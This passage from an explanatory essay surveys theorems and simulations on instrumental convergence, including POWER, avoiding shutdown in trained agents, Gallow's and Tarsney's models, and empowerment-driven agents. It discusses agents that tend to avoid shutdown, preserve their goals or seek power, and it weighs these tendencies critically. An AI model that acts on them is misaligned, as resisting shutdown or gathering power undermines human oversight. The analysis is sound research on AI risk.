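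Proposition 6.9 holds in every row of the table, but its count of permutations includes those that move the toll or the rent to the left side. An observer who knows that the toll is on the right therefore learns little from that count.

The result also depends on what is rewarded. Suppose the agent has three buttons and must press one at every step. In the right hallway the buttons choose the room, and everywhere else they do nothing. If rewards depend only on the final room, a patient agent still goes right with probability ¾. Now suppose rewards depend on the whole history of rooms and button presses over the ten steps after the agent chooses a door, with an independent draw for each history. There are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible histories behind each door, so going right is optimal with probability only ½.

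Most randomly chosen rewards for sequences of button presses would be very strange goals. But people do care about how they reach an outcome as well as the outcome itself. For example, someone may want never to have broken a promise. Whether most goals favour going right therefore depends on which goals we count.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) describes a case in which the tendency reverses. An agent has five possible first moves, four of which kill it. Most reward functions favour the safe move if rewards depend on where the agent ends up, but most favour a fatal move if rewards depend only on the first move itself.

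### Why more options aren't a reason to wait

The agent that goes right already knows which room it prefers, and that room is more likely to be on the right. It isn't going right to keep its options open. The distinction matters when an agent has to decide whether to use an exhaustible resource.

A probe has fuel for one burn. It can drift indefinitely with a full tank, or burn its fuel to reach one of three bodies and stay there. Each of these four states has a reward drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. While the probe drifts, it can still choose any of the four, so drifting has a POWER of 4/5, while each body has a POWER of only ½. But with probability ¾, one of the bodies has the highest reward, and the probe should burn its fuel immediately. It should keep its fuel only if drifting is itself the best state, which has probability ¼, and in that case it should never use the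 fuel.

An agent that wanted POWER for its own sake would always keep its tank full, but a reward-maximising agent usually doesn't, because it expects to learn nothing new and gains nothing by delaying. Similarly, Turner and colleagues point out that a patient robot in a room may enter a particular spot, but for most reward functions it won't stay idle there.

They also prove that the action leading to more POWER can be less likely to be optimal. In their example, one action leads to a state with a POWER of ¾ and another to a state with a POWER of ⅔, but the first action is optimal only a third of the time. From the more powerful state, the agent can reach every final state that it could reach from the other, and more. For most reward functions, though, going there is a detour that delays the agent's arrival at the best final state.

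These results support a narrower version of the convergence claim. Most goals give an agent a reason not to cut itself off from a large set of possible outcomes before it has reached the one it wants. They don't give it a reason to conserve resources once it knows which outcome to pursue. That reason would have to come from something these models leave out, such as the prospect of new information or uncertainty about its own future preferences.

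### Agents that don't maximise

Turner and Tadepalli extend the argument to agents that are not optimal. Their simplest example is a Pac-Man player with three possible outcomes: dying at once, eating a cherry or eating an apple. Suppose these are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Death is the best outcome in two of the six possible orders and the worst in two, so a player who maximises utility stays alive in four of them, and so does a player who minimises it.

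A satisficing player, who picks at random among all outcomes worth at least 3, also fits the pattern. In the two of the six orders where death is worth 0, this player always stays alive. In the other four, the player is equally likely to live or die.

These decision rules are all *retargetable*. Suppose a rule picks the smaller set of outcomes under some reward function, but n different ways of reshuffling the rewards would make it pick the larger set. If these reshuffled versions never overlap, then at least n/(n + 1) of the reward functions in every orbit favour the larger set or favour neither. The left room at the fork can swap places with any of three rooms on the right, which again gives ¾ for an agent that cares only about the rooms. This guarantee is stronger than the one half in Proposition 6.9, and it no longer requires the rewards to be independent. The result doesn't apply to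 a player who always makes the same move whatever the rewards, because that player is not retargetable.

If so many decision rules lead to the same behaviour, that behaviour is weak evidence of intelligence. A system that picks one of the four rooms at random as its destination goes right exactly as often as a patient maximiser with a random goal. A simpler system that picks a door at random goes right half the time. An observer who thinks an agent is equally likely to be a maximiser or the simpler system, and sees it go right, should raise the probability that it is a maximiser from 50% to only 60%.

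Turner and Tadepalli do suggest a connection between keeping options open and ability. The video game *Montezuma's Revenge* has far more possible screens outside the first room than inside it, so an agent that maximises a reward based on the final screen will usually leave the room. But the learning algorithm DQN isn't good enough at exploring to find its way out. No reward function can lead it to the other rooms, so it isn't retargetable towards them. Go-Explore, a later algorithm that explores much better, probably is. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable learning methods will be more retargetable and will therefore show stronger tendencies to keep options open. If they are right, such tendencies would be a somewhat better sign of ability than the Pac-Man example suggests, at least where options are hard to find.

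### Goals that come from training

AI developers don't choose reward functions at random, so Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, consider the case where training has already ruled out many goals. They define the *training-compatible goal set* as all the reward functions under which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal, and assume that the agent has learned one of them at random.

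More than one goal can usually explain the same behaviour. In the game CoinRun, for example, researchers trained an agent to reach a coin that was always at the end of the level. Both "reach the coin" and "reach the end" fit the agent's behaviour in training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Krakovna and Kramar then put the agent in a new situation, from which it can't reach any state that it visited in training. It can either shut down or do something else. Since training never tested the rewards of these new states, we can reshuffle those rewards and still have a goal that fits the training. If there are n states that the agent can reach and return to often enough, at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals lead it to avoid shutdown. With nine such states, that is at least 90%.

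Part of this result comes from how they model shutdown. The agent collects the reward for shutdown only once, and no reward is negative, whereas in Turner and colleagues' model an agent that enters a final state goes on collecting that state's reward forever. Suppose the agent's only alternative to shutdown is to stay in one room, and γ is 0.9. Staying is then worth ten times the room's reward. If both rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, shutdown is optimal only 5% of the time. If the agent collected the shutdown reward forever, shutdown would be optimal half the time.

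Krakovna and Kramar list their main assumptions, including a high discount factor, a finite number of states and a random choice among the compatible goals. The last is the hardest to accept because it treats what an agent wants in new situations as unrelated to what it learned in old ones. The CoinRun agent learned the wrong goal, but that goal carried over from its training levels. If training teaches an agent to stop when told to, that lesson might carry over too. Counting every possible reshuffling gives no extra weight to either kind of goal.

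### Three claims about convergence

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that discussions of the subject have run together three different claims:

- *Goal realisation* is the claim that certain things, such as power, would help an agent to achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations.
- *Goal pursuit* is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
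- *Catastrophic goal pursuit* is the claim that they would be likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently and catastrophically lose its power.

Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. An agent can therefore choose not to pursue something useful, or pursue it only within limits. Bostrom's definition of convergence moves from goal realisation to goal pursuit in a single sentence. Thorstad argues that this step needs its own defence, and that arguments for an AI catastrophe need the third claim.

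The theorems partly avoid the problem in the bank example, because a reward function includes everything an agent cares about. If robbery would offend the agent's scruples, it has a low reward, and a reward maximiser does whatever is optimal under its reward function. But we still have to ask how many of the agents that people might actually build would have such scruples.

Thorstad makes three objections to using Turner and colleagues' results as support for catastrophic goal pursuit. The first is that the theorems show, at most, that agents would tend to avoid being shut down and to put themselves in a good position to achieve their goals. An agent could do both for a benign purpose, such as saving the whales. Turner and colleagues do conjecture that patient agents would gather resources at the expense of others, but they don't prove it. Thorstad also cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow,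 who argues that disempowering humans might reduce an agent's options by leaving it with fewer others to interact with.

This objection doesn't weaken the convergence claim about options, which isn't about catastrophe, but Thorstad's next one does. He imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of connected states that an agent can never leave. Each state is a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, its options contain a copy of the options everywhere else, and by Turner and colleagues' theorem most reward functions favour going there. In the fork, replacing the left room with seven connected dream rooms would reduce the chance that right is optimal from ¾ to 3/10.

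Thorstad says his opponents can either accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, which gives designers an easy way to make agents harmless, or reply that a sophisticated agent would see that Dreamland's states are all much the same and value them alike. He has some sympathy for this reply, but it gives up the method of counting states that produced the result about shutdown. Pattanaik and Xu's rule has the same problem when it counts a blue car and a red car as two options. A defender of the theorems could count only states that differ in ways that matter to plausible goals. That seems reasonable, but it requires an assumption about goals, which counting permutations was supposed to make unnecessary.

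Thorstad's last objection is that an agent acts on its own values, not on permutations of them. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. We can swap the values of those two outcomes, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have turned out to prefer robbery. Adding blackmail and murder to his options greatly increases the number of permutations that favour a crime, but it doesn't make him more likely to have preferred one. Similarly, most permutations of an AI system's reward function might favour avoiding shutdown but rarely arise because of the way people train such systems.

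Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this. They say that we should expect an arbitrary reward function to encourage power-seeking only if we have no other information, and that we do have some, because designers try to specify good reward functions. They add that it may still be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. They also write that their results "do not mathematically *prove*" that superintelligent AI agents will seek power.

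Turner and Tadepalli (2022) also caution that they use the term "reward function" somewhat loosely to describe a trained agent's goals. In training, reward is a signal for adjusting a neural network, and the resulting network need not be trying to get reward. They add that their results may not be a cause for concern if an AI system shares human interests, or if its decisions can't be retargeted. They still conclude that sufficiently advanced training would tend to produce agents that seek power over the world. This conclusion goes beyond what they prove, and they call some of the steps leading to it speculation.

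Even if an agent values power, an observer may not be able to predict much. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that in many situations no useful measure of power ranks the agent's options, and that convergence is more informative when an agent has a chance to gain absolute or nearly absolute power. The options at the fork were easy to rank because the right side contained a copy of the left. If the left door instead led to a library and the right door to three kitchens, counting rooms would still favour going right, but an observer who thought the agent might want to read would have to know how likely that was.

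## Theorems about agents with randomly drawn goals

The agents at the fork receive a reward at each step for their current state, and the theorems about them depend on reshuffling those rewards among states. Two philosophers have asked whether the convergence claim holds without rewards. They let an agent care about anything, assume we don't know what it cares about, and ask what we can still predict about its choices.

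### Random desires

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, imagines a superintelligent agent whose desires nobody has designed. A *world* in his model is a way that everything might turn out, and the agent's desires are a function that gives each world a number for how well it satisfies them. Since we don't know the function, he treats each number as a random draw and makes three main assumptions:

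- Every world has the same average, so we don't expect the agent to like any world more than another.
- The draws are symmetric around that average, so a number 5 above it is as likely as a number 5 below.
- The draws are independent, so learning how much the agent likes some worlds tells us nothing about the others.

Suppose this agent, which maximises expected utility, makes a single choice. Gallow proves that for any two of its acts, whatever their consequences, it is as likely to prefer the first as the second. If some desires favour the first act, moving each world's number to the same distance on the other side of the average produces equally likely desires that favour the second. So if the agent can either seize a power station or leave it alone, and nothing it does later depends on this, each choice has a probability of ½.

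### Small worlds and grand worlds

With three or more acts, the chances of each act being the best choice need not be equal. Suppose one button brings the agent tea, another brings coffee, and a third picks between the two by coin toss. If worlds differ only in which drink arrives, the third button can never be the agent's single best choice, because its expected utility is halfway between the other two. Gallow calls this a *small-world* decision, in which different acts can lead to the same world. In a *grand-world* decision, each world also includes the act that led to it. Getting tea from a coin toss is then a different world from getting tea on request, and an agent that enjoys surprises might press the third button.

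Gallow thinks that real agents face grand-world decisions. An agent that wants to calculate the digits of π might dislike interrupting that work to disempower humanity, and he doesn't want a model that rules this out in advance. He says that Benson-Tilsen and Soares, and Turner and colleagues, assume small worlds.

In a grand-world decision with n acts, he proves, the agent chooses any given act with a probability of at least

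1 / 2ⁿ⁻¹

The guarantee is 25% for three acts and 12.5% for four. To see where the 25% comes from, suppose that the third button picks one of 100 drinks at random. The agent will probably like some and dislike others, so the button's expected utility will almost always be close to average. The agent presses it only if tea and coffee are both below average, which happens with a probability of about ½ × ½. (If the draws follow a normal distribution, the exact figure is 25.2%.) The guarantee falls quickly as acts are added, to about 0.2% with ten.

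### A bias towards leaving less to chance

The 100-drink button illustrates the first of Gallow's three biases. He measures how little an act A leaves to chance by

‖P_A‖ = √( Σ P_A(W)² )

where P_A(W) is the probability that the agent gives to world W if it performs A. The measure is 1 for an act with a certain result, 0.71 for a coin toss and 0.1 for a draw among 100 drinks. If desires follow a normal distribution, the agent's expected utility for an act varies in proportion to this number. An act that leaves less to chance is therefore more likely to be the best one available, and also more likely to be the worst. With tea, coffee and the coin toss, the agent picks the toss 30% of the time and each of the others 35%.

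Gallow sees no reason to think that gaining resources or technology generally leaves less to chance. An agent that improves its own mind may leave more to chance, since it can't foresee what it will choose afterwards. The bias toward leaving less to chance can even count against keeping options open. For example, an owner who clears a forest can better predict what she will have next year than one who waits for the botanists' report.

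### Choices in sequence

The other two biases appear when an agent makes several choices in a row, and philosophers disagree about how a rational agent should make such choices. A *sophisticated* agent predicts what it will want to do later and makes the best choice now given that prediction. A *resolute* agent picks the best overall plan at the start and sticks to it, even if abandoning it later would be better by the agent's own standards.

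Gallow illustrates the difference with an agent that wants only paperclips. The agent will have a chance to give away one paperclip. A predictor that is never wrong has already awarded it 100 paperclips if it will give one away, and none if it won't. Before choosing, the agent can give up 90 paperclips to avoid hearing the prediction. Suppose it judges an act by how glad it would be to learn that it had chosen that act. Once it has heard the prediction, giving away a paperclip can only be a loss, so it will refuse, and the predictor will have awarded it nothing. If it hasn't heard the prediction, giving away the paperclip is good news, because it means the agent already has the 100.

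The sophisticated agent therefore gives up 90 paperclips to avoid hearing the prediction and ends up with 9. The resolute agent listens to the prediction, gives away the one paperclip as planned, and ends up with 99. An agent that can bind its future self will behave like the resolute one.

Resolute and sophisticated agents both tend to prefer having more choices later. Suppose an agent is offered a different prize each day for ten days. Each day it can take the prize, which ends the game, or wait. If it is still waiting on the tenth day, it gets the last prize. Gallow, whose version doesn't fix the number of days, stipulates that a world consists only of the agent's choices and its prize. There are ten plans, each with a guaranteed result, and only one takes the first day's prize. If desires are normally distributed, the resolute agent is equally likely to pick any of the plans, so it waits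 on the first day with probability 90%. The sophisticated agent compares the first day's prize with the best of the other nine, and also waits with probability 90%.

He adds that this holds "all else equal", which is a demanding condition. Suppose taking a prize doesn't end the agent's choices, because on each remaining day it can use the prize in one of two ways. Taking the first prize then begins 2⁹ = 512 plans and waiting begins 511, so the agent is now about as likely to take the prize as to wait. Similarly, a probe that burns its fuel to reach a planet still has to decide what to photograph there.

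Similar reasoning produces a bias towards keeping one's desires. Suppose an agent will choose between *a* and *b* tomorrow, and can adopt new desires today that would make it choose *a*. If it keeps its old desires, it will choose whichever it now prefers. In a grand-world decision it may also care about the change itself, so it should change only if it prefers "*a* with new desires" to both "*a* with old desires" and "*b* with old desires". If all three values come from the same distribution, the agent keeps its desires with probability ⅔.

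Gallow considers goal preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list, but it has exceptions. One is an agent whose only goal is to press a left-hand button as often as possible. Pressing it makes the agent want to press the right-hand button instead, and pressing that one makes it want to press the left. The agent could keep its original goal forever by pressing only the right-hand button, but then it would never press the left one. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) go further in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* and argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

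### More choices without survival or wealth

Gallow denies that a bias towards having more choices is a bias towards staying alive or gathering resources, even though dead or destitute agents have very few choices. He imagines an agent that can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one in six chance of death. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. Most plans begin with playing, so a resolute agent that is equally likely to pick any plan will probably play. The bias is towards acts that may lead to more choices, and these can be more dangerous than acts that lead to fewer.

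If the agent can play at most twice, it has three plans (stop at once, play once, play twice), so the resolute agent plays the first round with probability ⅔. For a sophisticated agent with normally distributed desires, the probability is 64%. This result, which may seem absurd, follows from the assumption that the agent's values for worlds in which it dies come from the same distribution as its values for all other worlds. Death is therefore no worse on average than any other outcome. Most people would expect death to hurt an agent's other goals, but here it could do so only through what the agent could have done in the game had it survived, and survival only allows it to play another round.

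Resources can also fail to bring more choices. In Gallow's example, an agent that gets rid of humans then has fewer others to interact with. Acquiring resources also means giving up other things. Gallow doesn't try to become a billionaire, because he values the time it would take more than the wealth. Thorstad cites Gallow in *What power seeking theorems do not show* when distinguishing goal realisation from goal pursuit.

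Gallow concludes that the convergence thesis is "mostly false". He also warns that a bias toward an option doesn't make that option likely. For example, people who pick a number between one and a billion are more likely to choose 500,000,000 than 456,034, but very unlikely to choose either.

### An objection about improving technology

Jeremy Gillen, commenting on *Instrumental Convergence?*, a draft of the paper, objected that none of its models contain anything like the acts in dispute. Acquiring technology is useful because it puts an agent in a better position to act later. Even if two complete plans are equally likely to be the better one, the best plan overall could still be more likely to begin by improving technology than not.

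Gillen proposed a different test. The world is a list of 1,000 numbers, and the agent has a million steps to change them. An ordinary act changes one number by 0.01. If the agent spends a step improving its technology, it can change a number by 0.1 at every later step. Improving technology leaves the number of available acts unchanged and involves no chance, so none of the three biases should matter. Gillen expected improving technology early to be the better choice for most random desires.

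Gallow replied in *All of J. Dmitri Gallow's Comments + Replies* that he had wanted to prove things about every decision, not about a particular model. He was not at all confident about what the agent would do in Gillen's model. He thought that, in general, acts that bring more choices are favored because more plans begin with them, but disfavored if they leave more to chance. He had no idea which effect would be stronger.

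A much smaller version helps explain the disagreement. An agent has ten steps to change a single number, which starts at 0. At each step it can raise the number by 1, lower it by 1 or leave it alone. On the first step only, it can instead improve its tools, which makes every later change 10 instead of 1.

| What the agent cares about | Chance that improving its tools is the single best first move |
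|---|---|
| The whole history, with an independent value for each | 25% |
| The final number, with an independent value for each | 43% |
| Getting as close as possible to a random target between −90 and 90 | 83% |

In the first row there are four possible first moves, and the same number of histories follows each. In the second row, the agent can reach 19 final numbers from −90 to 90 with better tools, but 21 final numbers from −10 to 10 without them. The wider range helps a lot only in the third row, because an agent there that wants 57 is nearly as happy with 60.

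The dispute therefore depends largely on Gallow's assumption of independence. Other readers of the draft thought it unrealistic, and expected an agent to value similar worlds similarly. For example, someone who loves a garden will usually still like it if one flower is moved. This is a modest assumption, though it goes beyond pure ignorance of the agent's desires. If it holds, improving technology can be a convergent goal even when it doesn't bring more choices.

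### Power as a set of lotteries

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Christian Tarsney is more optimistic about finding some truth in the convergence claim. His agent moves through a decision tree, where it chooses at some points and chance decides at others, until it reaches one of at least three final outcomes. A complete strategy gives each outcome a probability, and this set of probabilities is called a *lottery*. An agent has more power at one point than at another if it can choose from a larger set of lotteries there.

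Tarsney also draws the agent's utilities at random, but doesn't assume that they are independent. He requires only that swapping utilities between outcomes doesn't change their probability, that no utility function is ruled out in advance, and that the agent has no chance of being indifferent between all outcomes. A ranking of branches is *weakly convergent* if a random agent is always at least as likely to take the higher-ranking of two branches as the lower. It is *strictly convergent* if the agent is always more likely to take the higher one, and *absolutely convergent* if the agent is certain to take it. These statements must hold for every distribution of utilities that meets the three conditions.

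He considers four ways in which one set of lotteries could be larger than another:

| Ordering | The more powerful branch offers | Convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | All the other branch's lotteries and some more | Strict |
| Interiority | Lotteries beyond the other's in every direction | Absolute |
| Permuted inclusion | A relabelled copy of the other's lotteries and some more | Weak |
| Permuted interiority | Lotteries beyond a relabelled copy in every direction | Strict |

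Suppose the outcomes are a book, a coat and a lamp. One branch offers a choice between the book and the coat, and another offers all three, so the second branch has more power by inclusion. An agent that likes the lamp best takes the second branch. Any other agent is indifferent between the branches, and Tarsney assumes that it picks at random. If ties between outcomes have probability zero, the probability that an agent takes the second branch is ⅓ + ½ × ⅔ = ⅔.

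To illustrate interiority, suppose one branch gives each of three prizes a probability of ⅓, and the other lets the agent raise any one prize to ½ and leaves the others at ¼ each. Every agent with a favourite takes the second branch and will run some risk to reach it. If the prizes are worth 1, ½ and 0 to an agent, the first branch is worth 0.5 and the second 0.625, so the agent would accept up to a 20% risk of ending up with the worst prize. An agent may therefore give something up for more options without valuing options in themselves.

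The permuted orderings ignore which particular outcomes an agent can bring about, which makes them more widely applicable but less reliable. In Tarsney's counterexample to strict convergence for permuted inclusion, the first branch gives the book a probability of ½, the coat ⅓ and the lamp ⅙. The second offers a choice between two lotteries, one that swaps the probabilities of the book and the coat, and one that gives the coat ⅔ and the others ⅙ each. The second branch therefore contains a relabelled copy of the first plus another lottery. But an agent that prefers the book to the coat takes the first branch, and one that prefers the coat takes the second, so an agent with randomly drawn goals is equally likely to take either.

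Permuted interiority fixes this by requiring room to adjust the lottery in every direction. For example, the second branch might offer only the swapped lottery but let the agent move up to five percentage points of probability from any prize to any other. If utilities are independent and uniform, the agent then takes that branch 60% of the time.

Tarsney argues that these orderings support several older claims about convergence. When an agent ceases to exist, only one lottery remains. If the agent could have brought about that same lottery by surviving and doing nothing, survival gives it at least as much power by inclusion. Free information never shrinks the set of lotteries available to an agent, for the same reason that it never lowers expected utility in Good's theorem. General-purpose resources such as money and energy might even give more power by interiority, though he admits that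 this requires a good deal of idealisation.

### Why no complete ranking works

All four orderings leave many pairs of branches unranked. Tarsney proves that no ranking can cover every pair and still be weakly convergent, with a strictly convergent part wherever it puts one branch above another. With three outcomes, the proof needs only two branches:

- *Veto*: the agent rules out one outcome, and the other two have a probability of ½ each.
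- *Boost*: the agent picks one outcome, which has a probability of ⅗, and the other two have ⅕ each.

Suppose the agent is easy to please, with two outcomes worth 1 and one worth 0. Vetoing the bad outcome guarantees it 1, while boosting a good one gives it ⅗ + ⅕ = ⅘ on average. Now suppose it is hard to please, with one outcome worth 1 and two worth 0. Vetoing a bad outcome gives it ½ on average, and boosting the good one gives it ⅗.

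Nearly all random agents take the veto if nearly all are easy to please, and the boost if nearly all are hard to please. Both distributions can satisfy Tarsney's three conditions, so ranking either branch above the other gives the wrong prediction for one of the distributions. Calling the branches equal doesn't help, because that would mean agents are equally likely to take either branch under every distribution.

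An observer who knows more about the distribution can predict the choice. If the outcomes are worth 1, m and 0 to an agent, it should take the veto whenever m is above ⅓, which has a probability of ⅔ when utilities are independent and uniform. Turner and colleagues' POWER measure can rank every state because it averages over one particular distribution. A similar average here is 0.625 for the veto and 0.6 for the boost, but the order would reverse if most agents valued the middle outcome little more than the worst. "Keep your options open" is therefore incomplete advice when an agent must choose between being able to prevent the worst outcome and being able to pursue the best.

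The proof matters much less for an agent that could gain absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No agent can do better than that by its own goals, whether it is easy or hard to please. Near-absolute power is almost as attractive, because small changes in the available lotteries change expected utility only slightly. Tarsney concludes that it will tempt most expected utility maximisers, unless they already expect to do very well without it or seeking it has very serious downsides.

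Suppose an agent with a veto can try for absolute power, but will get its worst outcome if it fails. The hard-to-please agent should try if its chance of success is above 50%. The easy-to-please agent already gets the maximum utility of 1 from the veto, so it should never try. Tarsney expects that we can learn less from convergence about agents in a world like ours, where even the most powerful have many rivals and seeking power usually means giving up something else, such as a quiet private life.

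### What counts as an outcome

Gallow and Tarsney disagree more about what an outcome should include than about the mathematics. In Tarsney's examples, a coat is the same outcome whichever branch leads to it. In a grand-world decision, coats reached by different branches are different outcomes, so no branch can include another's lotteries, and the first two orderings never apply. Tarsney accepts that absolute convergence fails if an agent can have any attitude to its own acts, since it might hate seeking power. He expects weak and strict convergence to still hold, because someone who knows nothing about the agent should think it as likely to enjoy seeking power as to hate it.

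The examples with the three prizes support him, at least when the values are independent. If a coat from the first branch and a coat from the second are separate outcomes, there are five prizes in all, and the branch with three has the best one with probability ⅗ instead of ⅔. If values are normally distributed, the agent that can raise one prize to ½ takes that branch only about 60% of the time, whereas before it was certain to. The tendency remains, but an observer can predict much less from it.

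They also disagree about how much it matters that more power is useful when gaining it requires no sacrifice. Gallow calls this uninteresting, because the same is true of birthday candles. He adds that a larger set of options can be a burden, since it takes longer to consider and may make others resentful. Tarsney agrees that real agents will rarely, if ever, have a choice that adds options without removing any. He thinks an idealised result can still be a useful approximation, as Good's theorem is even though information is almost never free.

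The accuracy of the approximation depends on what the agent loses by waiting. Suppose a probe can burn its fuel this year to reach one of three bodies, or save the fuel and decide next year whether to visit one of them or keep drifting. If only the destination matters, waiting includes every outcome that burning now offers, so the probe never has a reason to hurry. If the utilities of the four outcomes are drawn independently, the probe strictly prefers to wait when drifting is best, which has a probability of ¼, and is otherwise indifferent. If it picks at random when indifferent, it waits 62.5% of the time. But if arriving this year and arriving next year are different outcomes, waiting offers four outcomes and burning now offers three others, and the chance of waiting falls to 4/7, or 57%. If one of the bodies will also move out of range before next year, each choice offers three outcomes,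 and the probe is as likely to burn its fuel as to save it.

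## Simulated agents whose only aim is to keep options open

The agents in the theorems have particular goals, and they keep options open only when this helps achieve those goals. The identity claim is that intelligence consists in keeping options open. One way to test it is to build agents with no other aim and see which problems they can solve. The claim would gain support if they could solve many unrelated problems. If they could solve only problems whose solutions happen to leave many options, keeping options open would look like one goal among many.

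### Counting options in bits

To build such an agent, a designer has to turn "many options" into a number. One measure, *empowerment*, comes from information theory and depends on two older ideas. The first is *entropy*, which measures how uncertain an outcome is before anyone sees it:

H = −Σ p(x) × log₂ p(x)

Here p(x) is the probability of outcome x, and the result is in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, a draw among four equally likely cards has 2 bits, and an outcome that is certain has 0. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has about 0.47 bits.

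The second idea is *channel capacity*, the most information a signal can carry on average when the sender uses each possible signal with the best frequency. Suppose a lighthouse keeper can show a red or a white lamp, but fog makes a sailor mistake one for the other 10% of the time. Without errors, each signal could carry 1 bit. The errors remove 0.47 bits, so the capacity is 0.53 bits per signal. If the sailor is wrong half the time, he learns nothing from the lamp, and the capacity is 0.

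Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, treat an agent's body as such a channel. The agent's actions are the signals, and the receiver is the same agent a few steps later, looking at what its own sensors show. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel:

empowerment = max over p(a) of [ H(S) − H(S | A) ]

A is the agent's sequence of actions over the next n steps, and S is what its sensors show at the end. H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains about S given the actions. The maximum is over all ways of choosing actions, so the measure depends on what the agent could do, not on what it does.

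Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014) point out in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* that, in a world without chance, the formula reduces to the logarithm of the number of different results the agent can bring about. Suppose an agent on a square grid can move north, south, east or west, or stay put, and can see where it is.

| Where the agent is | Different results after one step | Empowerment |
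|---|---|---|
| In the open | 5 | 2.3 bits |
| Against a wall | 4 | 2 bits |
| In a corner | 3 | 1.6 bits |
| In a pit it can't leave | 1 | 0 bits |

When the agent in the open plans two steps ahead, it can reach 13 cells, which raises its empowerment to 3.7 bits. In the pit, its empowerment stays at 0 however many steps it plans.

Empowerment measures only the variety of outcomes that the agent can control. If the agent stood on ice and slid to one of the five cells at random whatever it did, its next position would still have an entropy of 2.3 bits, but its empowerment would be 0 because its actions would make no difference. Unlike POWER, empowerment does not involve rewards.

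Klyubin and colleagues chose empowerment because many things that living creatures seek seem to give them more options. Sugar gives a bacterium more time to move somewhere better, rank gives a chimpanzee more choice of mates, and money gives a person more opportunities. They suggest that empowerment could guide an organism where evolution has not yet supplied a more specific drive. This proposal is much weaker than the identity claim. It makes empowerment a useful default goal, and they explicitly treat it as a utility to maximise.

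### What the empowered agents did

Their best-known test uses a pole hinged to the top of a cart. Engineers often test control methods on this set-up, usually with the explicit goal of keeping the pole upright, but Klyubin and colleagues gave their agent no such goal. It could push the cart left or right with a force of 10 newtons and sense the pole's angle. Ten pushes in a row make 1,024 possible sequences, and the agent's empowerment depends on how many different final angles those sequences can produce.

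If the pole starts at rest, empowerment is highest when it stands upright. Empowerment drops to zero beyond a certain tilt, because the pole will fall whatever the agent does. The agent balanced the pole by looking just one step ahead each time and picking the push that led to the state with more empowerment.

Some states have slightly more empowerment than the upright pole, by about 0.07 bits. In these states, the pole leans to one side but is already swinging back towards the top. The agent can't reach them with its own pushes, so it settles for the upright position.

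Salge and colleagues put a similar agent in a world it could rebuild, modelled on the video game *Minecraft*. It could walk, pick up a block of earth, put it down elsewhere or destroy it. Before each action the agent tried out 1,000 random sequences of 15 actions in a perfect simulation of the world, and counted how many different places it could end up in. It then took the action that led to the highest count.

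Three versions of the agent, identical except for how they could move, changed their worlds in very different ways. The one that could climb a single block dug holes and built staircases. The one that could fly had no use for earth, so it dug up the blocks in its path and destroyed them. It could not make new blocks, so it was using up a finite resource to gain more room to move. Maximising options and conserving resources are therefore different aims, and here they conflict.

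The third agent could neither fly nor climb, and it usually stayed where it was. If it had dug down, it could never have climbed out again. Even while it stayed on the surface, it counted the places underground among its options, because empowerment gives full credit for a place the agent can enter only once and never leave. Its behaviour therefore only resembles the forest owner's caution. Salge and colleagues mention a variant, "sustainable empowerment", which counts only places from which the agent can return. For this agent, that would leave just the nine positions on the surface.

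In another world, a stream of lava separated the agent from most of the land. The agent picked up a block at a safe distance from the lava, laid it over the stream and crossed. It chose one action at a time rather than planning a bridge, and each step increased the number of positions it could reach later. It also avoided touching the lava, which would have killed it. A dead agent can't move, so it has only one possible future position and an empowerment of zero.

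These results are impressive for a single rule that doesn't mention poles, stairs or bridges. But in every case, the behaviour that looks clever also gives the agent more places to go. None of the tests involved a problem whose solution would leave the agent with fewer places to go.

### Causal entropic forces

The physicist Alexander Wissner-Gross, who defends the identity claim in his essay for Edge, based it on work with the mathematician Cameron Freer. Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013), in *Causal Entropic Forces*, start from physics instead of from an agent with sensors. They consider all the paths a system might follow over the next τ seconds and calculate the entropy of those paths. They then add a force that pushes the system in whichever direction this entropy rises fastest:

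F(X₀, τ) = T_c × ∇S_c(X, τ), at X = X₀

S_c(X, τ) = −k_B × Σ Pr(path | X) × ln Pr(path | X)

X₀ is the system's present state, S_c is the entropy of the paths that start from state X, and T_c sets the strength of the force. For a system that moves continuously, the sum becomes an integral. Canessa (2013), in *Comment on Phys. Rev. Lett. 110, 168702 (2013)*, compares these equations with his own and argues that he had published the main relations a decade earlier.

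*The entropic basis of collective behaviour* (2014) explains that the principle treats all available future paths as equally probable. Suppose one door leads to four options and another to one. All five paths are equally likely, so four in five agents take the first door. This resembles the fork in the theorems about reward, except that these agents have no goal that one of the options might satisfy.

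Wissner-Gross and Freer applied their force to four simulated systems: a particle in a box, a pole on a cart, and two puzzles, one modelled on tool use and the other on cooperation. The pole would hang down without the force, but stands upright under it. According to *The emergence of complex behaviors through causal entropic forces* (Hewitt, 2013), the upright pole has a greater variety of options for its future motion.

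The abstract of *Causal Entropic Forces* describes tool use and social cooperation as two defining behaviours of the human "cognitive niche", and reports that the force can make both emerge spontaneously in simple physical systems. It suggests that the result may lead to a general thermodynamic model of adaptive behaviour. According to Gizmodo's *How Skynet Might Emerge From Simple Physics*, Wissner-Gross extends the idea to intelligent behaviour in general. In Live Science's *Physicist Proposes New Way To Think About Intelligence*, Simon DeDeo, who studies biological and social systems at the Santa Fe Institute, called the paper provocative and "not science as usual".

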